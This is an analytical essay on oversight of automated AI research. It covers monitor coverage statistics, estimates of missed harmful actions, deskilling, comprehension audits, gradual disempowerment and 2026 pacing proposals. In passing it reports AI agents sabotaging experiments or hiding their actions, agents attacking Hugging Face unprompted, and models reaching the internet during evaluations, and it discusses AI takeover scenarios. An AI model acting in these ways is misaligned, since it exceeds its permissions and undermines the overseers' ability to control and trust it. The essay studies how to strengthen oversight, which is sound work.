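Researchers who no longer write code could spend that time on checking, but they could also spend it on making AI more capable, which would increase the need for oversight. That need already seems to be growing at Anthropic, where METR found that models now improve about twice as fast as before. If the company releases models at the same intervals, there will be about twice as much change to examine in each one.

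Chan and colleagues also warn that if AI research needed far fewer people, a handful of researchers might decide whether to develop dangerous capabilities. This problem concerns society's influence over its institutions, so better checking inside a company would not solve it.

### Measures of the gap

Chan and colleagues propose a survey about major decisions, such as launching a large training run. The survey can also record what oversight people exercised over the AI system's part in each decision. The more AI contributes to such decisions, the more oversight they need, because mistakes are so serious. The survey would not show whether the decisions were good.

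Reviews of past defects come closer to measuring the gap itself. A company would take a random sample of AI's work, including code, data analyses and records of how AI monitored training runs. For each item, it would record whether and how closely a person had reviewed it, how much AI had helped with the review, and what defects came to light. It would also record whether each defect came to light during the review, before the work went into use, or afterwards.

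The timing matters because a count of defects found in review can be misleading. In the example above, staff found 15 defects both before and after AI's output doubled, and the extra 40 defects would have appeared only later, if at all. Comparing work that received the same level of review would also show whether AI's error rate had changed. But checks designed to catch human mistakes may miss the kinds of mistake AI makes. Chan and colleagues also rate these reviews as the most laborious of their oversight measures. They would be especially worried if AI's role in major decisions and its defect rate rose together.

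Companies can also count incidents in which an AI system tried to subvert the research, for instance by sabotaging an experiment or hiding what it had done. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that OpenAI promised in September 2026 to publish regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, and disclosed six cases. Such counts are hard to interpret because better detection also raises them.

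According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the evidence available to outsiders on automated AI research depends almost fully on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

### Anthropic's monitoring in August 2026

Anthropic published the most detailed of these releases together with its automation index. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Raj reports that an automatic monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month.

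A second system examines the agents' records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. According to Mint, these go through further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach people.

At that rate, a billion decisions would lead to about 21,000 blocked actions in the month, or nearly 700 a day. People see one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that the second system flags one or two cases in 1,000. If this figure covers the same transcripts, the agents produce 50 to 100 million a week, and people see about one in every 1 to 2 million of them.

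If 30,000 agents run day and night, they work about 5 million hours a week. If a person spends an hour on each of the 50 cases, there is one hour of human review for every 100,000 hours of agent work. Reading all the flagged transcripts, at 15 minutes each, would take more than 600 full-time reviewers.

So people review very little of the agents' work through this system. That may be acceptable, since the automated review is supposed to spare them the trivial cases. Fifty cases may be enough if the least serious ones are harmless, but if those are real problems, there are probably more just below the cut-off. Anthropic could help outsiders judge this by publishing how many of the 50 cases its staff confirmed as problems and how serious the lowest-ranked ones were.

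The staff who assign the work also see its results, so human supervision isn't limited to the 50 cases, but it is less clear how closely they look. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied users of its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to stop approving each step and instead intervene when something looks wrong, which works only if they notice. There is less evidence from other kinds of work, since software engineering accounts for nearly half of agents' activity on Anthropic's public interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

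### Errors that nobody caught

The number of blocked actions depends on how often agents do something harmful and how often the monitor catches it. Anthropic's figure could therefore come from well-behaved agents and an excellent monitor, or from badly behaved agents and a poor one. The table assumes that every block was justified.

| Harmful actions the monitor catches | Blocked in August | Missed in August |
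|---|---|---|
| 99% | 21,000 | about 200 |
| 50% | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| 10% | 21,000 | 189,000 |

A count of blocks can look best when a safeguard has failed completely, because an inactive filter blocks nothing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 11 months, during which contractors had 133 million exchanges with its models. Low numbers of blocks would not have alerted anyone. Delays in stopping a system also matter. Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* mentions an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone stopped it.

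Chan and colleagues suggest estimating how much a monitor catches by instructing an AI system to misbehave in a copy of the company's working environment and counting how many attempts the monitor detects. The result may not apply to real work, because an AI system may misbehave differently when instructed to than when unprompted.

People could also read a random sample of the transcripts that no system flagged. If they read 3,000 and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 contained a problem they would recognise (the usual approximation is 3 divided by the sample size). With 50 million transcripts a week, that would still allow for up to 50,000 with problems. Random samples are good at revealing common errors but would almost certainly miss a single catastrophic one.

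If two reviewers check the same work, the overlap between the errors they find gives an estimate of how many both missed. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the errors that the first one found, so they probably found about half of all the errors, which puts the total at about 60. Together the reviewers found 50 different errors, leaving about 10. This works only if the errors one reviewer misses are unrelated to the errors the other misses. Two copies of the same AI model would tend to miss the same errors, and the estimate would be much too low.

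### Fuller records and AI-assisted checking

Automation could well make work easier to supervise, because AI agents leave detailed records of what they did, whereas a human researcher's notebook omits most of the false starts and many of the reasons. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes how the company searched its records for evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. The company found four such evaluations, all built by the same outside partner. No employer could search its staff's past work so thoroughly. However, the records helped only after the event, and Chan and colleagues caution that a model's account of its own reasoning can be misleading.

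AI can also do much of the checking. In the earlier example, 65 of the 80 defects got through after AI's output doubled. If an AI reviewer first examined all 2,000 pieces of code and caught 60% of the defects, 32 would remain. Staff would find 6 of those in the 500 pieces they review, and 26 would get through, almost the same number as before the output doubled. The improvement would be smaller if the AI reviewer mainly caught defects that people would have found anyway.

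Some kinds of checking have already improved greatly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test called CORE-Bench, in which AI has to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. Few human reviewers have time to rerun a paper's analysis, so AI that can do so adds a check that most research never had, although it can't show that the analysis was the right one.

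The fair comparison for AI review is human review, which missed the errors that Axiom Math's software found in published papers. AI reviewers need only computing power, so checking can grow along with the work, whereas human code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic.

This argument leaves open who checks the AI reviewer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), cites an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who said staff had no choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read another's output. About one model generation earlier, people had still been reading the code. If nobody can judge either copy's work, the second copy adds a check but doesn't help people understand the work.

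### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate the parts of a job they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

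Operators lose skills they don't practise. When the machine fails, the situation is probably unusual, so they need more skill than they did when they ran the plant by hand every day. They also need time to work out what is happening, whereas someone already in control would know. People monitoring a machine can't stay alert for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. If a company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator may have no way to tell whether a particular decision is right.

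The most reliable machines may therefore require the most operator training. If an automatic system fails once in ten years, an operator might have to take over only four times in a career. Simulators help, but only with faults that someone has thought of.

Bainbridge also observed that the operators of her day had learned the job by doing it manually, and their successors would not have that experience. This is her most important point for a projection to 2100, because today's researchers supervise AI with skills they learned by writing code and running experiments themselves. By 2100, everyone who learned that way will probably have retired.

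### Evidence on loss of skill

The best-known medical evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to point out possible growths. The centres then did some examinations with the AI and others without it, depending on the date.

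The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

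This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Three months is also too short to show whether the doctors had lost a skill or had come to expect a prompt. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, then take it away and see whether detection rates recovered.

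In a randomised trial for Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them fairly junior, to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Only some could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

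The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill people need most when they supervise AI-written code. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had it write the code, but participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more careful learners. The quiz came immediately after a short task, so it didn't measure what people would know after a year of working with AI.

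The two studies support different parts of Bainbridge's argument. The colonoscopy results suggest that experts can lose a skill, and the trial shows that beginners can fail to acquire one. The trial is stronger evidence because participants were randomly assigned, but it is small. Neither study tested people who supervise automated research.

Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Few people can still work out a square root by hand, but this causes few problems because calculators almost never fail and a second one can confirm the answer. But supervisors of AI research need their skills for as long as the AI makes mistakes that other machines don't catch.

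### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing directly whether staff still understand their work. They point out that a person can approve a result at AL4 without understanding it, and they quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code has grown while human review comments per line have fallen. This is only indirect evidence of declining understanding, because better code could explain part of the fall.

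In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose an important piece of a team's work, such as a finished experiment or a change to the training method. The people responsible for it then explain it without help from AI, in a meeting that resembles a thesis defence. Somebody on the team must understand each key aspect, though no one person has to understand them all. The team must thoroughly understand the design, the process and how the code behaves, and know the findings well. It doesn't have to explain a model's behaviour if nobody in the industry could.

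A team that fails must stop developing that work, and the company must hold back any release that depends on it, until the team fixes the problem. The team can appeal. After repeated failures, the unit loses its permission to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases.

Auditors can check only a sample. If a company's staff fail to understand 20% of its projects, an audit of 10 projects chosen at random has an 89% chance of including at least one that they don't understand (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If they fail to understand 1%, the chance is about 10%. The method suits its stated aim of finding systematic failures, but it would usually miss an isolated one.

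Passing an audit doesn't mean the work is correct, because a team can understand a flawed experiment well and still not see the flaw. Staff could also prepare by memorising an AI-written summary, though good auditors would ask what would happen if some part of the experiment were different, which a summary might not cover. Bodkin and colleagues expect accountability to have a better effect than encouraging memorisation, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation.

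Setting the pass mark is also difficult. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues argued that red lines for AI research become less relevant to the actual danger as they become more concrete. A company could satisfy its auditors about each project even if nobody understood how its thousands of projects interact. The auditors would also need as much expertise as the staff they question, and they may lose it over the decades in the same way.

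Competition is another obstacle. A company that pauses projects whenever its staff can't explain them will fall behind competitors that don't, so few companies are likely to adopt strict audits unless their competitors have to as well.

The hardest objection is that AI may produce correct and valuable results that no person can understand. For example, a strict audit might have blocked OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, which its assessors didn't claim to understand fully. Auditors could make an exception where software has verified the result and people understand exactly what it states. That would cover much of mathematics but very little of biology or AI research. In those fields, a company would have to either give up results its staff can't explain or use them without knowing why they work.

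## Judging whether people keep control of society

People could check every piece of machine work and still lose influence over society, because much of their influence comes from being needed. Employers have to pay enough to keep their workers, and a government that depends on workers' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If machines did the work, employers and governments would have less reason to do these things, even if the machines made no mistakes and followed every instruction.

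### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops this argument in detail. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, because people steer institutions deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because institutions rely on human work, which ties them to human interests without anyone planning it. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century, so people drive most demand and supply.

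Machines could remove that reliance, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to speed this up. A company that requires human approval acts more slowly than a rival that doesn't, and a country with human soldiers and officials may fall behind one that automates both. Workers and employers also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes people even less competitive. This could happen even if nobody plans it and no AI system seeks power.

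People could then lose influence in several areas at once. Companies could spend their AI profits on lobbying for laws that favour more automation. If the state replaced lost wages with payments, people would depend on a state that no longer relied on their taxes. People who got their news and advice from AI might also find it harder to organise against these changes. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the decline starts in culture, because people's values determine how they vote and regulate. It claims that recommendation algorithms have already shifted election results, but cites only a source from 2014, so this part of the argument is mostly conjecture.

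Oppressive governments have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, and could collapse if too many refused to cooperate. An automated state would not have that weakness, so Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could be permanent.

Only some of the premises depend on the machine share, and they depend on different units.

| Premise | Does the machine share matter? | Unit |
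|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | No, this is a claim about the present | – |
| Competition rewards handing over more work | Only indirectly, since machines have to be better or cheaper first | – |
| Workers lose bargaining power | Yes | Essential tasks |
| The state stops depending on taxpayers | Yes | Spending, because it determines who earns the income |
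| Soldiers and officials can no longer block orders | Yes | Tasks and decisions in those services |
| Losses in one area spread to the others | No | – |

A forecast in one unit can therefore support one premise and undermine another. In the earlier task model, for example, machines could do 90% of the tasks and still receive less than half of the spending. People would then earn more than half of all income, and the government would still need their taxes. The few people who did the last essential tasks might have more bargaining power than workers have now, because their strike could stop everything. The premise about taxes becomes much stronger if Restrepo is right that wages will become a negligible share of income.

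Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but direct a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose the economy grows twentyfold while wages fall from 60% to 5% of income. Total wages still rise by two thirds, so most people might not notice a problem. But if AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy, the prices of necessities could rise faster than wages. Falling living standards would therefore be a late sign that people were losing control of the economy.

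*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while people still did some essential work, disempowerment could stop partway. The claim that institutions serve people mainly because they need them is also hard to test, because no society has run without human work. The closest cases are countries whose governments get most of their revenue from oil or minerals.

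### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to resources such as oil and minerals. Economists speak of a resource curse when ordinary citizens of a country rich in these resources fare worse than those of countries with more varied economies. One explanation is that a state living on resource income, known as a rentier state, has little reason to invest in its people or answer to them. A government living on income from AI would have the same incentives. In an earlier essay, Drago wrote that advanced AI would displace people, as coal had displaced wood as the fuel of civilisation.

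Resource-rich countries have had very different histories.

| Country | Institutions when resource income became large | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Established democracy | Still a democracy, which saves much of its oil income in a public fund |
| Botswana | New democracy | Regular elections, and a peaceful change of governing party in 2024 |
| Saudi Arabia | Absolute monarchy | Still a monarchy without national elections, but prosperous |
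| Venezuela | Dictatorship | Democracy from 1958, which later governments dismantled in the 21st century |

Resource income doesn't determine the outcome by itself. Norway and Botswana suggest that institutions can survive a windfall if they exist before it arrives, which is encouraging for today's democracies. Venezuela shows that democracy can both develop and fail in an oil state. Four cases can't establish a general rule, and larger studies disagree. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods in a 2011 study and found no general tendency for resource income to make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that a harmful effect appears after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and kept more of the profits. If they are right, it matters a great deal whether AI profits go to the state, a few companies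 or a broad public.

We also have to distinguish prosperity from influence. Citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly well off but have little say over the government. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, wrongly groups both countries with Venezuela as places where most citizens live in abject poverty. In Qatar, foreigners do most of the work, and citizens live comfortably without much political power. The situation in these three Gulf monarchies resembles relative disempowerment more than absolute disempowerment.

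The comparison probably understates the problem in one respect. Norway still depends on its people, because most adults work and pay tax, and even an oil monarchy needs human soldiers and officials. AI could replace these workers, soldiers and officials. But unlike oil, AI could also advise citizens, expose corruption and help people organise, if they had access to systems the government didn't control.

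### Fewer people in charge of more work

Automated research could shift power from some people to others long before people as a whole lost any. A laboratory director who now needs thousands of researchers might need only a few assistants and enough computing power. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an unlikely but severe case in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy in very few hands and breaks democratic institutions.

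Large organisations are hard to misuse partly because many people have to cooperate. Suppose each person who works on a clearly illegal project has a 0.5% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one person does so is 99% with 1,000 people (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰) and 5% with 10. This calculation assumes that people decide independently. A director could also choose the ten most loyal employees, which would lower the chance further.

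AI developers could restore some of this protection by training AI systems to refuse illegal orders and by keeping records that outsiders can inspect. But the people who control the training could remove the refusals, so someone outside the company would have to check what the systems refuse. Competition between companies and countries also limits any one group's power, although it encourages them to hand over more work to AI.

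### Ownership and votes without work

People may not need to work to stay in charge. Shareholders own companies they have never worked for, and pensioners in democracies keep their property and their votes. Rights can also outlast the dependence that helped create them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical argument that states became more responsive because they needed taxpayers and soldiers, but Britain and the United States ended conscription decades ago without taking away anyone's vote.

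However, both countries still needed taxpayers, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day. These examples show that rights can survive the loss of one kind of dependence, but not that they would survive the loss of every kind. Votes may also lose their effect if politicians rely on AI to draft laws, explain them and carry them out, because even the winners of real elections might be unable to change much.

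Owners' share of the economy can shrink even while their holdings grow. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Suppose today's owners hold 99% of all capital and newer AI-run companies hold 1%. If the owners' capital grows by 5% a year and the companies' by 15%, the owners' share falls to about half after 50 years and to 11% by 2100.

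*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form for companies that AI systems run and people own. It answers the objection that such companies would speed up disempowerment by arguing that the gains from automation have to go somewhere, and that a human owner has no reason to let an AI system spend the company's assets on its own goals. This is a good reply to the fear that humanity as a whole would lose its property, if owners can tell what their companies are doing. But it doesn't help people who own nothing, and the paper accepts that other kinds of disempowerment need political remedies.

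### AI that represents people

AI systems could also act for people who can't keep up with an automated economy. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests faithfully and quickly. A tenant's delegate could read every planning proposal in the city and object to any that affected the tenant, which few people have time to do.

People might lose control of society even if their AI delegates were perfectly loyal. If a company and all its competitors told their AI systems to cut costs by removing human approval, each system would do what its owner wanted, but together they would leave people with less influence. Richer people could also afford better delegates.

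A delegate might also change what a person wants. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that before people compete with independent AI agents, they will compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, people lose influence even though a person still approves everything. Researchers could test for this by having a random sample of people study an issue without their delegates and then comparing their decisions with the delegates' choices.

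Some people in AI companies go further and would let well-designed AI systems make important decisions outright. Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism* reviews this debate as of 4 December 2026. The AI researcher Jan Leike disavows the idea. Boaz Barak, another AI researcher, wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor AI, but believes this will fail on the current path. The OpenAI researcher roon replies that handing over control is easy to oppose in principle, but that organisations which bet on AI have done better than others. This is the competitive pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe. Zvi sees no good alternative except not building superintelligent AI.

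### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this picture in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and laws change slowly. They think human work will shift during that time towards specifying what AI should do and controlling how it does it. Factory work changed in a similar way when machines took over manual work and people began to operate and maintain them.

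Narayanan and Kapoor argue that competition needn't end human control, because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes and a sensible company will pay to prevent them. They also point to controls that don't require people to be as intelligent as the AI system, such as limited permissions and automatic shut-offs. For example, a bank can limit how much an AI agent may spend without understanding how the agent chooses its purchases.

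The evidence up to 2026 mostly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. AI led a quarter of Anthropic's research under supervision but none of it alone, and few firms elsewhere had handed over much work. It is harder to judge whether specifying and controlling AI would remain human work until 2100. If AI became better at those tasks too, competition would favour companies that automated them. Mistakes are also only expensive for a company if it has to pay for them, and no company has to pay for a gradual loss of public influence. Their position is therefore strong for the next few decades, but for the end of the century it depends on a limit to AI's abilities or on rules that keep people involved.

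Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* uses the history of other technologies to support a similar view. Its two writers, who say they have no special expertise in AI, argue that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that practical remedies are closer at hand. This is a good reason to start with familiar measures such as security rules and liability. The argument is weaker for gradual disempowerment, which involves no accident or attack that those measures could prevent.

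### Three outcomes of a high machine share

A machine share of 95% could leave people with full control or with none. At least three outcomes are possible:

- **Reversible delegation.** People could take the work back, or give it to different machines, before the interruption did serious harm.
- **Practically irreversible dependence.** People could not do without the machines, but they still decide what the machines do.
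- **Loss of control.** People can no longer change what the machines do in ways that matter, even if they formally have the authority.

Whether people can take work back from machines depends on how much time they have. If a water company's tanks hold three days' supply and it needs three weeks to find and train manual operators, it can't reverse the automation in an emergency. A planned return is easier. Suppose a country wanted people to take back work that needs 100 million workers, and that each skilled person could train two others a year. This would take three years if 5 million skilled people were left, and seven if only 50,000 were, provided those few were good enough teachers and the country could wait.

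Dependence on machines doesn't have to lead to disempowerment. Nobody could run today's telephone networks with human switchboard operators, but governments still regulate them and customers can still change provider. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. A dictatorship that a later generation could overthrow would not qualify.

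Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, its unsupervised spending, its part in major corporate decisions and the complexity of laws. These figures would show how exposed a society is, but most could rise in all three outcomes. The complexity of laws is an especially weak sign, since few people can follow tax law even now. Watching what happens when people try to change something would be more informative.

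| Test | Reversible delegation | Irreversible dependence | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off one AI system for a week | People or another system take over | Only another AI system can take over | Nobody is able or allowed to switch it off |
| Pass a law that AI-run companies oppose | It takes effect | It takes effect, but slowly and at high cost | It passes, but behaviour doesn't change |
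| Cut the budget of an automated agency | Spending falls as planned | Spending falls, but services suffer badly | Spending continues by other routes |
| Ask staff to explain and change a major decision | They can do both | They can change it, with help from independent AI | They can do neither |

Governments could run the first test every year in essential services, much as companies rehearse for power cuts. Several failed attempts to change something would be much better evidence of lost control than machines doing a large share of the work. A low number of conflicts would be weak evidence that people have control, because people rarely overrule a system that gives them good advice. Zvi reports that Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, wants companies to tell the government how much of their AI development has become automatic. Such reports would help show when testing is most urgent.

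The tests also need to cover different groups. If a company's ten directors can change its AI systems at will but no voter or court can, society has lost control even though the directors still have it.

### Proposals to slow automated AI development

In 2026, these concerns became part of a political dispute about AI research itself. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for the ability to slow development, which governments apparently lacked, rather than for an immediate halt.

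In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development and could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The other was an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, joint limits among companies in democracies, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

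*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of self-improvement, and pace further progress. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI has benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model before using it to improve later ones, and has delayed the next model's main training by six weeks, to January 2027. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the proposed laws might require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

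How much a waiting period slows AI development depends on its length. Suppose a company used to finish a model every 120 days and now finishes one every 60 with AI's help. If all work on the next model had to stop during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the interval to 74 days, and a 60-day wait would return it to 120. In practice, the company could keep working with its previous model, so the effect would be smaller. Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI told TechCrunch that even the proposed legal waiting periods were too short.

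#### The case for a pause

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project went further, calling on companies to pause or substantially slow development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argued that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and that using an unsafe one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They also thought China could probably steal the training method.

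In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) explained the main disagreement with Amodei's second essay. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the US lead over China. He therefore argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. It should resume only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as it could without losing to China. The dispute depends largely on how long the safety work will take, and nobody has a reliable estimate.

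Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board speaking only for himself, also thinks that companies should probably slow down now. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed permanently banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced AI development until federal rules exist.

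Other critics doubt that AI companies should set the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI liked Amodei's second essay but pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported did none of what the essay recommends. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the embedded evaluators have not received the full employee-like access the companies promised. These objections are good reasons to put Amodei's proposals into law rather than rely on promises, but they don't show that the proposals are wrong.

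#### The opposition and the question of China

According to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, yapay zekayı olabildiğince "hızlı" geliştirme çağrısı yaptı*, President Trump rejects a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage, and claims there is a conspiracy around the idea of AI getting out of control. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

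Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, told CBS News in September that the industry should move "as fast as we can". He calls the choice between fast innovation and safety a false one and expects AI to make America more prosperous. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* adds his condition that moving fast should not mean releasing unsafe products. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, reports that he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, weeks after advising laboratories to pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two statements can be consistent, since a company can slow down without a rule that makes every company do so. His condition about released products doesn't cover AI that a company uses internally to build more AI. Nvidia also earns more when its customers build faster.

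Trump's argument about China is more serious, but it assumes that China would keep advancing at the same speed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the United States could probably slow down somewhat and keep its lead. These estimates are uncertain, and they don't support a pause of many years without an agreement. China's government has shown little interest in an agreement on Amodei's terms. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

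An agreement would also need a way to detect cheating. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes an October proposal by more than two dozen researchers for a pause of about ten years in making chips that can train new leading models. Factories would instead make chips that can only run existing models. This could work because a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips, though governments would still have to deal with existing chips.

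By early December, no such law or agreement was in force. Punto Informatico considers a US law more likely once Democrats control Congress in January 2027, but Trump could veto it. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have kept releasing advanced models while slowing some of their work.

Even a ten-year halt in training new AI models would not stop the machines' share of work from rising, because organisations could keep handing work to existing models. The halt would give people more time to prepare for AI that they might not be able to control. To prevent a gradual loss of influence, they would also have to use that time to decide who owns the machines, how to tax them and which decisions people should keep for themselves.
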